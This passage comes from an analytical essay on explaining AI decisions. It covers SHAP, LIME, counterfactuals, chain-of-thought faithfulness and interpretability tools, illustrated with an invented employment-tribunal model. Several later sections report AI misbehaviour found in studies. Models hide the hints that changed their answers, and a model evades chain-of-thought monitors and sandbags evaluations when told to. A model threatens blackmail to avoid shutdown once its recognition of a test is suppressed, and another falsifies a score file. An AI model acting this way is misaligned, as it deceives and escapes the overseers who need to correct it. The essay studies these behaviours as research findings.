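φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds at that point.

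The formula needs a baseline, which supplies values for the features we don't know. Suppose every unknown fact counts as 0. The three facts can be added in six orders. The missing hearing adds 0.5 in the three orders where long service comes before it and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Long service also gets 0.25, by the same reasoning. The lawyer adds 0.1 in every order. The three values add up to 0.6, the difference between Ruth's score of 0.8 and the baseline score of 0.2.

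Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that explain an output by adding up feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the scores and the base value to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent feature to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its score does not fall. The equally weighted fit fails local accuracy because it gives Ruth 0.675, which differs from the model's output.

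They also showed that a weighted linear fit produces Shapley values if the case itself and the baseline get infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact for both. For Ruth, the result is 0.2 + 0.25*A* + 0.25*B* + 0.1*C*. Only the constant differs from the equally weighted fit, so the new fit meets the three conditions but still doesn't capture the interaction. If Ruth subtracts 0.25 to estimate her score with a hearing, she gets 0.55, which is still a win. The model actually scores that case 0.3, so she would lose.

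One remedy is to score pairs of features as well. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a version of SHAP for decision trees that estimates such interactions. For Ruth, this kind of method would correctly give 0.5 to the combination of no hearing and long service, and 0 to either fact alone. But a model with 50 features has more than a thousand pairs, and that many scores are almost as hard to read as the model itself.

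Shapley values are also hard to compute, because 30 features form more than a billion sets, each with its own *v*(*S*) to calculate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that exact calculation is NP-hard and that SHAP's general version relies on approximations that assume independent features and a linear model. A neural network that people can't read is usually not linear, so a published SHAP value may be only an estimate of the Shapley value.

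### The choice of baseline

An employee with a hearing, short service and no lawyer is one possible baseline. Analysts often use the average score over a dataset instead. If all eight kinds of claim are equally common, that average is 0.375, which leaves a smaller difference between Ruth's score and the baseline to divide among the features. The baseline could also be another person. The table shows how Ruth's Shapley values change with the baseline.

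| Baseline | No hearing | Long service | Lawyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing, short service, no lawyer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average of all eight cases | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| Hearing, long service, no lawyer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Hearing, short service, lawyer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

All four rows are correct. The third explains why Ruth's score is higher than that of a colleague who got a hearing. Both have long service, so long service can't explain the difference between them. A list of SHAP values is therefore incomplete unless it states the baseline that the score is compared with.

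The analyst also chooses which output to explain. If that output is the final result, with 1 for "win" and 0 for "lose", then under the first baseline the missing hearing and long service score 0.5 each, and the lawyer scores zero.

When features are correlated, SHAP scores also depend on how the unknown features are averaged. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by averaging them only over cases that share the known features, but the usual shortcut treats the features as independent. Suppose half of the employees in the records have both long service and a lawyer, and the other half have neither. Under the definition, long service and the lawyer each get about 0.108 relative to the average, because knowing one reveals the other. With the shortcut, they get 0.1875 and 0.05, as before. The shortcut reflects the model's formula better, but it requires scoring long-serving employees without lawyers,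 who don't appear in the records. The definition avoids such unrealistic cases, but it gives the same score to two facts that the model treats very differently.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. In their example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. They argue that this can help her understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the lender having to describe the inside of the model.

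To find a counterfactual for a case *x*, a program searches for the altered case *x*′ that gets the desired output with the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′). Ruth is winning, so her counterfactual would show what would have made her lose. Either a hearing or short service alone would have lowered her score to 0.3, and she would have lost. Without a lawyer, her score would have been 0.7, and she would still have won.

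Both counterfactuals are exactly true of the model, unlike the conclusion Ruth might have drawn by subtracting a SHAP value. But they don't reveal the interaction. LIME's equally weighted formula has no interaction, yet it produces the same result as the model in all eight cases, so it has the same counterfactuals. The counterfactuals also leave out the lawyer, who added 0.1 to the score. If the threshold were 0.75 instead of 0.5, losing the lawyer would have flipped the result too, although the formula for the score would be the same.

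Which change is "smallest" depends on how we compare changes in features such as income and debt. Suppose a borrower could get the loan either by earning £15,000 more or by owing £6,000 less. The second change is smaller in pounds, but the first may be easier for someone about to be promoted. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals and choosing them partly by what the person can change. They also suggest changing related features together, since a higher income may require a different career.

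An explanation that lists only changes a person can make may leave out information she needs to contest the decision. In the loan example, suppose the model refuses applicants who earn less than £45,000 *and* belong to an ethnic minority, and accepts everyone else. The borrower's counterfactual about income is then true and gives her useful advice. But if the bank leaves out ethnicity because she can't change it, she won't learn that a white applicant with the same income would have got the loan.

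Wachter and colleagues do not claim that a counterfactual is true of the world outside the model. They mention someone who trusts a person because he is a Capricorn. If a lender's model also used star signs, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in January" could be a correct counterfactual explanation of its output.

### Inferring what the model would do

People often read a positive feature score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. For example, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

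Ruth's model shows how this can go wrong. A claimant who has long service and a lawyer, and whose employer held a hearing, scores 0.3. The hearing gets a Shapley value of zero against the all-zero baseline, because the baseline also has a hearing. Yet without a hearing she would have scored 0.8 and won.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result for continuous features, such as income, that applies to every complete and linear method. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. When the model has no interactions between features, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get by itself. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

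Suppose someone sees only the score for income and has to say whether the model's output rises or falls with income near this applicant. Her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "rises", and her specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "falls", each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem implies that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in this sense the score is no better than a guess.

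A model with income as its only feature shows why. If the model's output for the applicant is 0.6 and its average output is 0.5, completeness fixes the score for income at 0.1, whatever the slope. Two models could therefore give income the same score even though one's output is rising at her income and the other's is falling. The proof constructs such pairs for any number of features, using piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can reproduce.

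This result concerns the worst case, and it requires a class of models rich enough to contain these pairs. For linear models, the scores show the right direction. Training might also tend to produce models whose scores are less misleading, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For simple curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of the score is wrong between 25 and 50 per cent of the time under the conditions they set.

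They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, training ten neural networks on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the feature's score could be used to predict the direction of the change, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better on simple tables, but every method was about as good as guessing on images.

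SHAP's defenders can reply that its scores are meant only to divide up the difference between this output and the baseline. The theorem doesn't affect that use. Lundberg and Lee also report that SHAP agreed better with people's intuitions than earlier methods did, but intuitive scores can still mislead someone about what would happen if a feature changed. A refused borrower can't rely on a SHAP value to find out whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. In Ruth's case, one run without the lawyer is enough to show that she would still win.

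### Retraining and correlated features

A feature score describes only one trained model. If every late claim in the records came from someone without a lawyer, as in the earlier example, SHAP would attribute the prediction entirely to lateness in one of the equally accurate models and entirely to the missing lawyer in another, and each explanation would be faithful to its model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turns this into a short proof about global rankings, which order features by their average importance across many cases. Suppose two features are correlated, and training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model does, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking is unfaithful to one of the models unless it ranks the two features as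 tied, which makes it incomplete. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

They tested how often this matters by retraining models with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In lending data, for example, a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and they write that either can rank higher about half the time. They propose reporting ties where features are interchangeable and averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which they say reduces reversals to below 1 per cent.

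The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and parts of it need caution. It states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. A computer has checked the proofs, which shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The central argument is still sound, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

Caraker and colleagues' argument is weaker when they apply their result to the notices American lenders must send to refused applicants, because their theorem concerns a ranking over many cases and a notice concerns one person. Their remedy also doesn't suit a notice, because an average over 25 other models is a stable account of what such models tend to use but may not describe the model the bank used to refuse that applicant.

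### Disagreement and concealment

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same output of the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP. The methods often differed on which features were most important, how to rank them, and whether a feature had pushed the output up or down. Most of the data scientists interviewed for the paper had encountered such disagreements in their work, and many settled them by using whichever method they preferred.

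Ruth's model suggests that much of this disagreement need not involve any mistake. Depending on the settings, a missing hearing gets 0.1875, 0.25, 0.33 or 0.5, and each number correctly answers a slightly different question. A claimant still has reason for concern, because the organisation that runs the model also chooses the settings. To avoid mentioning that lawyers affect the score, it can compare Ruth with someone who has a lawyer, or explain the result instead of the score. Either choice gives the lawyer feature a value of zero without making any published number incorrect.

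An organisation can also design a system to produce misleading explanations. LIME and the usual version of SHAP run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and several colleagues trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases. Their system decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless model, based on an irrelevant feature, when it detected an artificial one. On real data about American defendants, the explanations tended to name the irrelevant feature as the main cause, even though race had determined the output in every real case. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

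This trick works because the method explains what the system does with artificial cases. An auditor who compared the system's outputs for real defendants of different races with similar records would probably notice the bias. But she would need access to those cases, and a person who receives only an explanation of their own case can't make this comparison.

### The "bait and switch"

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object to these methods even when everyone is honest. They argue that supporters of LIME and SHAP promise the actual reasons for a decision, but the methods provide only a rationalisation after the fact.

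In one invented example, a law school admits students by two numbers, a college grade average of up to 4.0 and a score on an admission test. A simple linear formula makes 9 mistakes in 150 and a small neural network makes 6, so the school uses the network. The network's boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, and the school explains a rejection by fitting a straight line to part of it. A line that fits well near a test score of 165 is badly wrong at 175. An applicant with a score of 175 who relied on that line would expect to get in with a grade average of about 3.0, but she actually needs at least 3.4.

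LIME would fit a separate line for her, but Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse. Two rejected applicants could then receive different formulas, neither of which gives the right result for both. Babic and Cohen compare the school to a woman who turns a man down because she "won't date men under six feet" and is later seen with a man who is five foot eight.

However, giving different people different explanations need not be insincere. A missing hearing counts for 0.5 in Ruth's case and nothing in a new employee's, so an accurate account of its effect must differ between them. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that LIME's formula is accurate near the case it explains. The school misleads its applicants if it presents such a formula as its general admission rule.

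Babic and Cohen also compare an explanation program to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. She looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison, so she tells him that this was the reason. If the paroled prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, the T-shirts would have fitted the decisions equally well. They argue that an explanation program can't distinguish between these two explanations either.

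The comparison understates what LIME does, because the clerk only looks at past decisions, while LIME runs the model again on altered cases. If the judge were a program, the clerk could resubmit the prisoner's file with a different T-shirt and see that the decision stayed the same. The clerk resembles a method that fits a simple model to old inputs and outputs without any new tests.

Babic and Cohen are more convincing about planning. A rejected applicant wants to know which number to improve and by how much. Suppose the school admitted everyone for whom (test score / 100) + (grade average / 2) was more than 3.5. A student with a perfect 4.0 average could work out that she needed a test score above 150. She couldn't reliably work this out from an approximation that holds only close to her present scores. Babic and Cohen therefore prefer interpretable models where these are accurate enough,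 though they oppose a general legal requirement to use them. Their argument has less force against counterfactuals, which come from running the model itself rather than an approximation.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has suggested that people mostly need to know whether a decision follows their community's rules, rather than what actually caused it. In her example, a bank doesn't know why its model refused a loan. She thinks the bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score. Mathilde Cohen had earlier argued that the law rarely requires judges to state their real reasons.

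Babic and Cohen answer with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the first slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap had grown too wide, the second may not slow down at the next thick cloud, and the planes could collide. Either would have been a good reason to slow down. A borrower who raises her credit score on the bank's advice may likewise be refused again if the model was responding to something else. Babic and Cohen also imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never applies this standard to white defendants. Each explanation might be acceptable by itself, but together they would hide discrimination.

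This is a good reason to want the actual causes, but knowing them doesn't settle Hadfield's question about the rules. Suppose we rename fact *C* in Ruth's model from "the employee has a lawyer" to "the employee filed her claim on time". The formula, LIME weights, Shapley values and counterfactuals all stay the same. Yet the law requires filing on time, while having a lawyer is no ground for ruling in someone's favour. Babic and colleagues, in their later paper, write that post hoc methods provide normative reasons at most. For Ruth's lawyer, SHAP doesn't provide even that. Its score of 0.1 correctly reflects an influence on the output, but someone who knows employment law has to judge whether that influence is acceptable. It may be acceptable in a forecast but not in a ruling.

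## Do a language model's written reasoning and inner workings reveal its reasons?

A SHAP value needs someone to interpret it, but a language model can state reasons in ordinary sentences. If the employee's adviser asks why the claim will fail, the model may write that the employee filed after the deadline and had no good excuse. A lawyer can check both statements against the law and the facts, but can't tell from reading them whether they influenced the model's output.

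Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought can therefore help cause the answer, unlike a post hoc explanation. Companies train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this makes them more accurate on hard problems.

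However, the model is still a black box, and the original question stays in the input, so anything in it can also affect the answer directly. A chain of thought can therefore be plausible (convincing to a reader) without being faithful. Suppose the phrase "claimant failed to" makes a model answer "lose", but its chain of thought discusses only the deadline. That discussion may be plausible and even legally correct, but it isn't faithful because it omits the phrase that led to the answer.

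### Planting a hint

Because nobody knows everything that causes a model's answer, researchers add a cause themselves and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In one version, the solved examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) always had the correct answer in the same position. Models such as GPT-3.5 then chose answers in that position more often on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern.

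In an example from Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, a model was asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. It correctly chose the Mississippian culture, but switched to Hohokam when the prompt added that a Stanford professor thought that was the answer. One response said that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the professor's choice deserved respect. Another never mentioned the professor and asserted that the Hohokam were known for their temple mounds.

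Chua and Evans counted only questions on which a model switched to the suggested answer, and used another language model to judge whether the text acknowledged the hint's influence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the professor's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged other hints less often, such as a black square marking the suggested answer (25 per cent). When the user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model gave that as its reason for switching. Models also changed 1 to 5 per cent of their answers without any hint, so a few of the switches may have had another cause, and in those cases a text that left out the hint would have been accurate.

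Training may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of model. Developers usually trained ordinary models with a reward model, which scores a whole response by how much people would like it. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that hid the hint. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct, which put less pressure on R1 to make its reasoning look good.

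Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a larger study in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

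DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The score depends heavily on how the texts are judged. Young classified the same texts by two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and three other models judged the texts in which it found none.

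| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got the answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Tags in the text contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |

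A text can mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently. The word search counts this text as faithful, but a judge looking for dependence may not. I would therefore not rely much on any single percentage, including the low ones from 2025. All the studies support the conclusion that models often leave out something that changed their answer, and that the rate depends on the model and the hint.

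The final answer, which may be all that a user reads, leaves out more than the chain of thought does. Using a rough keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He interprets this as suppression, although a short answer naturally omits most of what came before it. But some statements are false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied that the question contained a hint and then gave the answer the hint suggested.

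### Unfaithful or incomplete?

A chain of thought can't list everything that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests therefore misclassify incomplete accounts as unfaithful. They ran the usual test on three fairly small models, and it classified at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then replaced each of these with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so in those cases the chain of thought had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

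A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for Hohokam, and that argument may then lead it to answer "Hohokam". Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that part of a hint's influence works this way. When it does, the argument is a real cause of the answer, not a mere rationalisation. But a reader who sees only the argument will not know that the model would have argued for the Mississippians if the professor had chosen them.

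Their other evidence is less convincing. They generated many responses to each question and found that one model had a close to 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single responses are often just incomplete. But if the attempts are independent, a model that mentions the professor in 13 per cent of its responses will do so at least once in 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. The employee gets one response, which would leave the professor out 87 per cent of the time.

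Whether an omission matters depends on the reader's purpose. A student learning about the Hohokam mainly needs the argument to be correct. A litigant contesting a decision needs to know about the factor that changed it, and an account that omits this factor is inadequate for her even if every factor it mentions contributed to the decision in some way.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read chains of thought for signs that a model is about to do something harmful, such as cheating on a test or sabotaging code. Even an incomplete chain of thought can serve this purpose if it shows the misbehaviour often enough for a person or another program to catch it. Researchers call this property monitorability.

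On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the system card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

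OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. They therefore show what Astra can conceal when told to, but not how often it conceals anything in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Astra's design may also set a precedent. It uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

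### From Dallas to Austin

The main alternative is to examine the network itself. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal steps turn an input into an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains one way of doing this. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, applies the method to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

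They first look for features. In this field, a feature is an internal pattern that often corresponds to a concept, not a column in a table. Because a single unit can take part in several concepts, Anthropic's researchers train a second network to imitate part of the first with far more units, few of which are active at once. Training minimises

Σ ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* ‖*w*‖ *a*),

where *y* is the output of part of a layer in the original model, *ŷ* is the imitation, *a* is how active a feature is and *w* is the list of its outgoing weights. The researchers choose λ and *c*. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features and penalises using many of them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the second network had 30 million features. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text that activate it. If they are all about Texas, she calls it "Texas".

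Next, the researchers trace the connections between features for a single prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them. If the "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 towards a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 0.6. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, can contain millions of connections. Removing the less important ones typically cuts the number of features by a factor of 10 and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph accounted for. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

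For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The last step is to intervene in the original model, because the graph describes only the imitation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, because changing the supposed cause changed the output as predicted. LIME also measures how changes affect the output, but it changes only the input, so it can't identify a step in between.

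### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same method showed that the model's account of its own arithmetic was false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network approximates the total, while another works out the last digit exactly. For instance, if the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5, only 95 fits.

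When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from human-written texts but had to develop its own way of adding. Other models also use unfamiliar methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral, and propose that the models add numbers by something like turning the hands of a clock.

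The school method justifies Claude's answer even though it is a false explanation of how Claude reached it. Anyone who doubts that 36 + 59 is 95 can confirm it by following the steps. The two internal paths are the true explanation, but nobody would teach them to a child as a proof. If Claude had answered 85, following the steps and carrying the 1 would have revealed the mistake, but not what caused it.

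The model gave this account after answering. In other examples, the researchers examined reasoning written before the answer and found that it was sometimes faithful. When Claude was finding the square root of 0.64, its features included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it was finding the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than the successful swap of Texas for California, because the method captures only part of what the model does.

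### Words a model is ready to say

A model's account of its own processing would be more trustworthy if it drew on the same internal states as the processing. Gurnee and colleagues found that some internal states of the Claude models contribute to both, but many don't (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what a model is ready to say even if it never says it. At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers *h*. The researchers calculate how a small change to *h* would alter the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers *J* for each layer. The lens then calculates

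softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)),

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's own table for turning its final state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest shares are the words that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The researchers call the patterns linked to these words the J-space.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to pick a sport silently and then name it. The lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby". Another prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. So the model used the same kind of internal state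 both to report what it had picked and to reason silently.

*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Without the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

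In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model's report about the language and its use of the language depended on different internal states, so the report could be false while the writing was unaffected.

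The lens may also help where a chain of thought conceals something. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown, but never did. While it read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising a test. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the numbers. Anthropic thinks this reveals the model's intentions. I think it is weaker evidence, because the word could describe what the model was doing to the data rather than what it intended, and the summary mentions no intervention in this case that would distinguish the two.

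People outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because its weights are not public. But Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### What the methods miss

These graphs still capture little of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They needed a few hours to understand how the model handled a prompt of some tens of words, whereas a chain of thought can run to thousands. The graphs also leave out a large part of the network, the attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so a graph can show that information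 moved from one word to another but not why.

The imitation is also only approximate. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest imitation of a small 18-layer model on tokens that the model predicted correctly but not very confidently, and its top choice matched the model's for 50 per cent of them. To study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but they acknowledge that matching outputs don't guarantee the same mechanism. This is the Rashomon effect again, now between a model and its imitation. Interventions help to show whether the mechanisms differ, but the way researchers perform them automatically produces some of the agreement inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

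The Jacobian lens has similar limits. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, so the basic version would normally miss "unfair dismissal". Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are also mostly noise.

People also choose the labels. Lindsey and colleagues call their simplified diagrams "subjectively determined". They chose labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. Automated labeling still depends on people's choices. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model groups the 50 most influential features, with instructions to prefer names that make the graph easy to read and to leave grammatical features out of the groups.

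An intervention can show that a feature affects a model's output without showing that the feature's label is right. Suppose researchers study a model that predicts tribunal decisions, find a feature that activates on summaries of hopeless claims, and name it "weak case". When they suppress it, the output changes from "lose" to "win". The same thing would happen if the feature responded to phrases that judges write after ruling against someone. To tell which, the researchers would have to test the feature on weak cases without such phrases and on strong cases with them.

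### When the cause is known

If these problems were solved, a researcher could show that a feature for late filing, or one for having no lawyer, had caused the output "lose" in the employee's case. As with Ruth's SHAP values, the researcher would still need employment law to judge whether that cause was a proper ground for rejecting the claim.

A feature like this is closer to a motivating reason than a weight in the phrase table is, at least if the model can report it and combine it with other facts. But a motivating reason can still be a bad reason, as the corrupt Chancellor's was.

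*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts a more favourable example, from medical research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to suggest what to ask a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Its suggestion depended on features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed those features, its top suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of trouble with the gallbladder or bile ducts. A doctor would recognise preeclampsia as a good reason for the original question, because she knows which symptoms it causes and how urgent it is.

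A model trained only on medical books from the 1950s might recommend the old, drastic surgery for breast cancer. Researchers could correctly trace that recommendation to a feature representing the theory behind the surgery, but they would need clinical trial results to learn that the theory was wrong.

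## Can a system give reasons that justify a decision?

In the preeclampsia case, the researchers found what the model had used, but a doctor had to supply the justification. Other methods produce an argument in terms that a doctor or lawyer would recognise, without using the model's inner workings. Much of this work comes from law, where people already argue from precedents, which are earlier decisions that a court has to follow or at least take into account.

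### Grace, Nadia and Owen

Suppose the Employment Appeal Tribunal, whose rulings bind employment tribunals, once decided a case for an employee called Grace. Her long service and the lack of a hearing counted in her favour, and a prior warning counted against her. Nadia and Owen now bring their own claims.

| | Factors for the employee | Factors against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | No hearing, long service | Prior warning | Won |
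| Nadia | No hearing, long service, clean record | None | Must win |
| Owen | No hearing, long service | Prior warning, theft | Open |

Nadia has everything that helped Grace, plus a clean record, and nothing counts against her, so a tribunal that ruled against her would contradict the ruling in Grace's case. Unlike Grace, Owen stole from his employer. The tribunal may still follow Grace's case, or it may distinguish it by arguing that the theft is a relevant difference. It could also distinguish Grace's case from that of an employee who lacked something that helped Grace, such as long service.

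Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, use a precise version of this rule by the philosopher John Horty. A new case *F* must go to side *s* if *s* won some earlier case *c* for which

pro(*c*) ⊆ pro(*F*) and con(*F*) ⊆ con(*c*),

where pro and con are the sets of factors for and against *s*, and ⊆ means "is a subset of". Some features come in degrees, such as years of service. The new case must then be at least as favourable as the old one on each of them.

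One binding ruling is enough for this rule to apply, however many employees like Nadia have won. Nadia can cite the precedent to the tribunal as a reason, and a tribunal that ignores it makes a legal mistake. But if Grace should have lost, following the rule repeats that error in Nadia's case.

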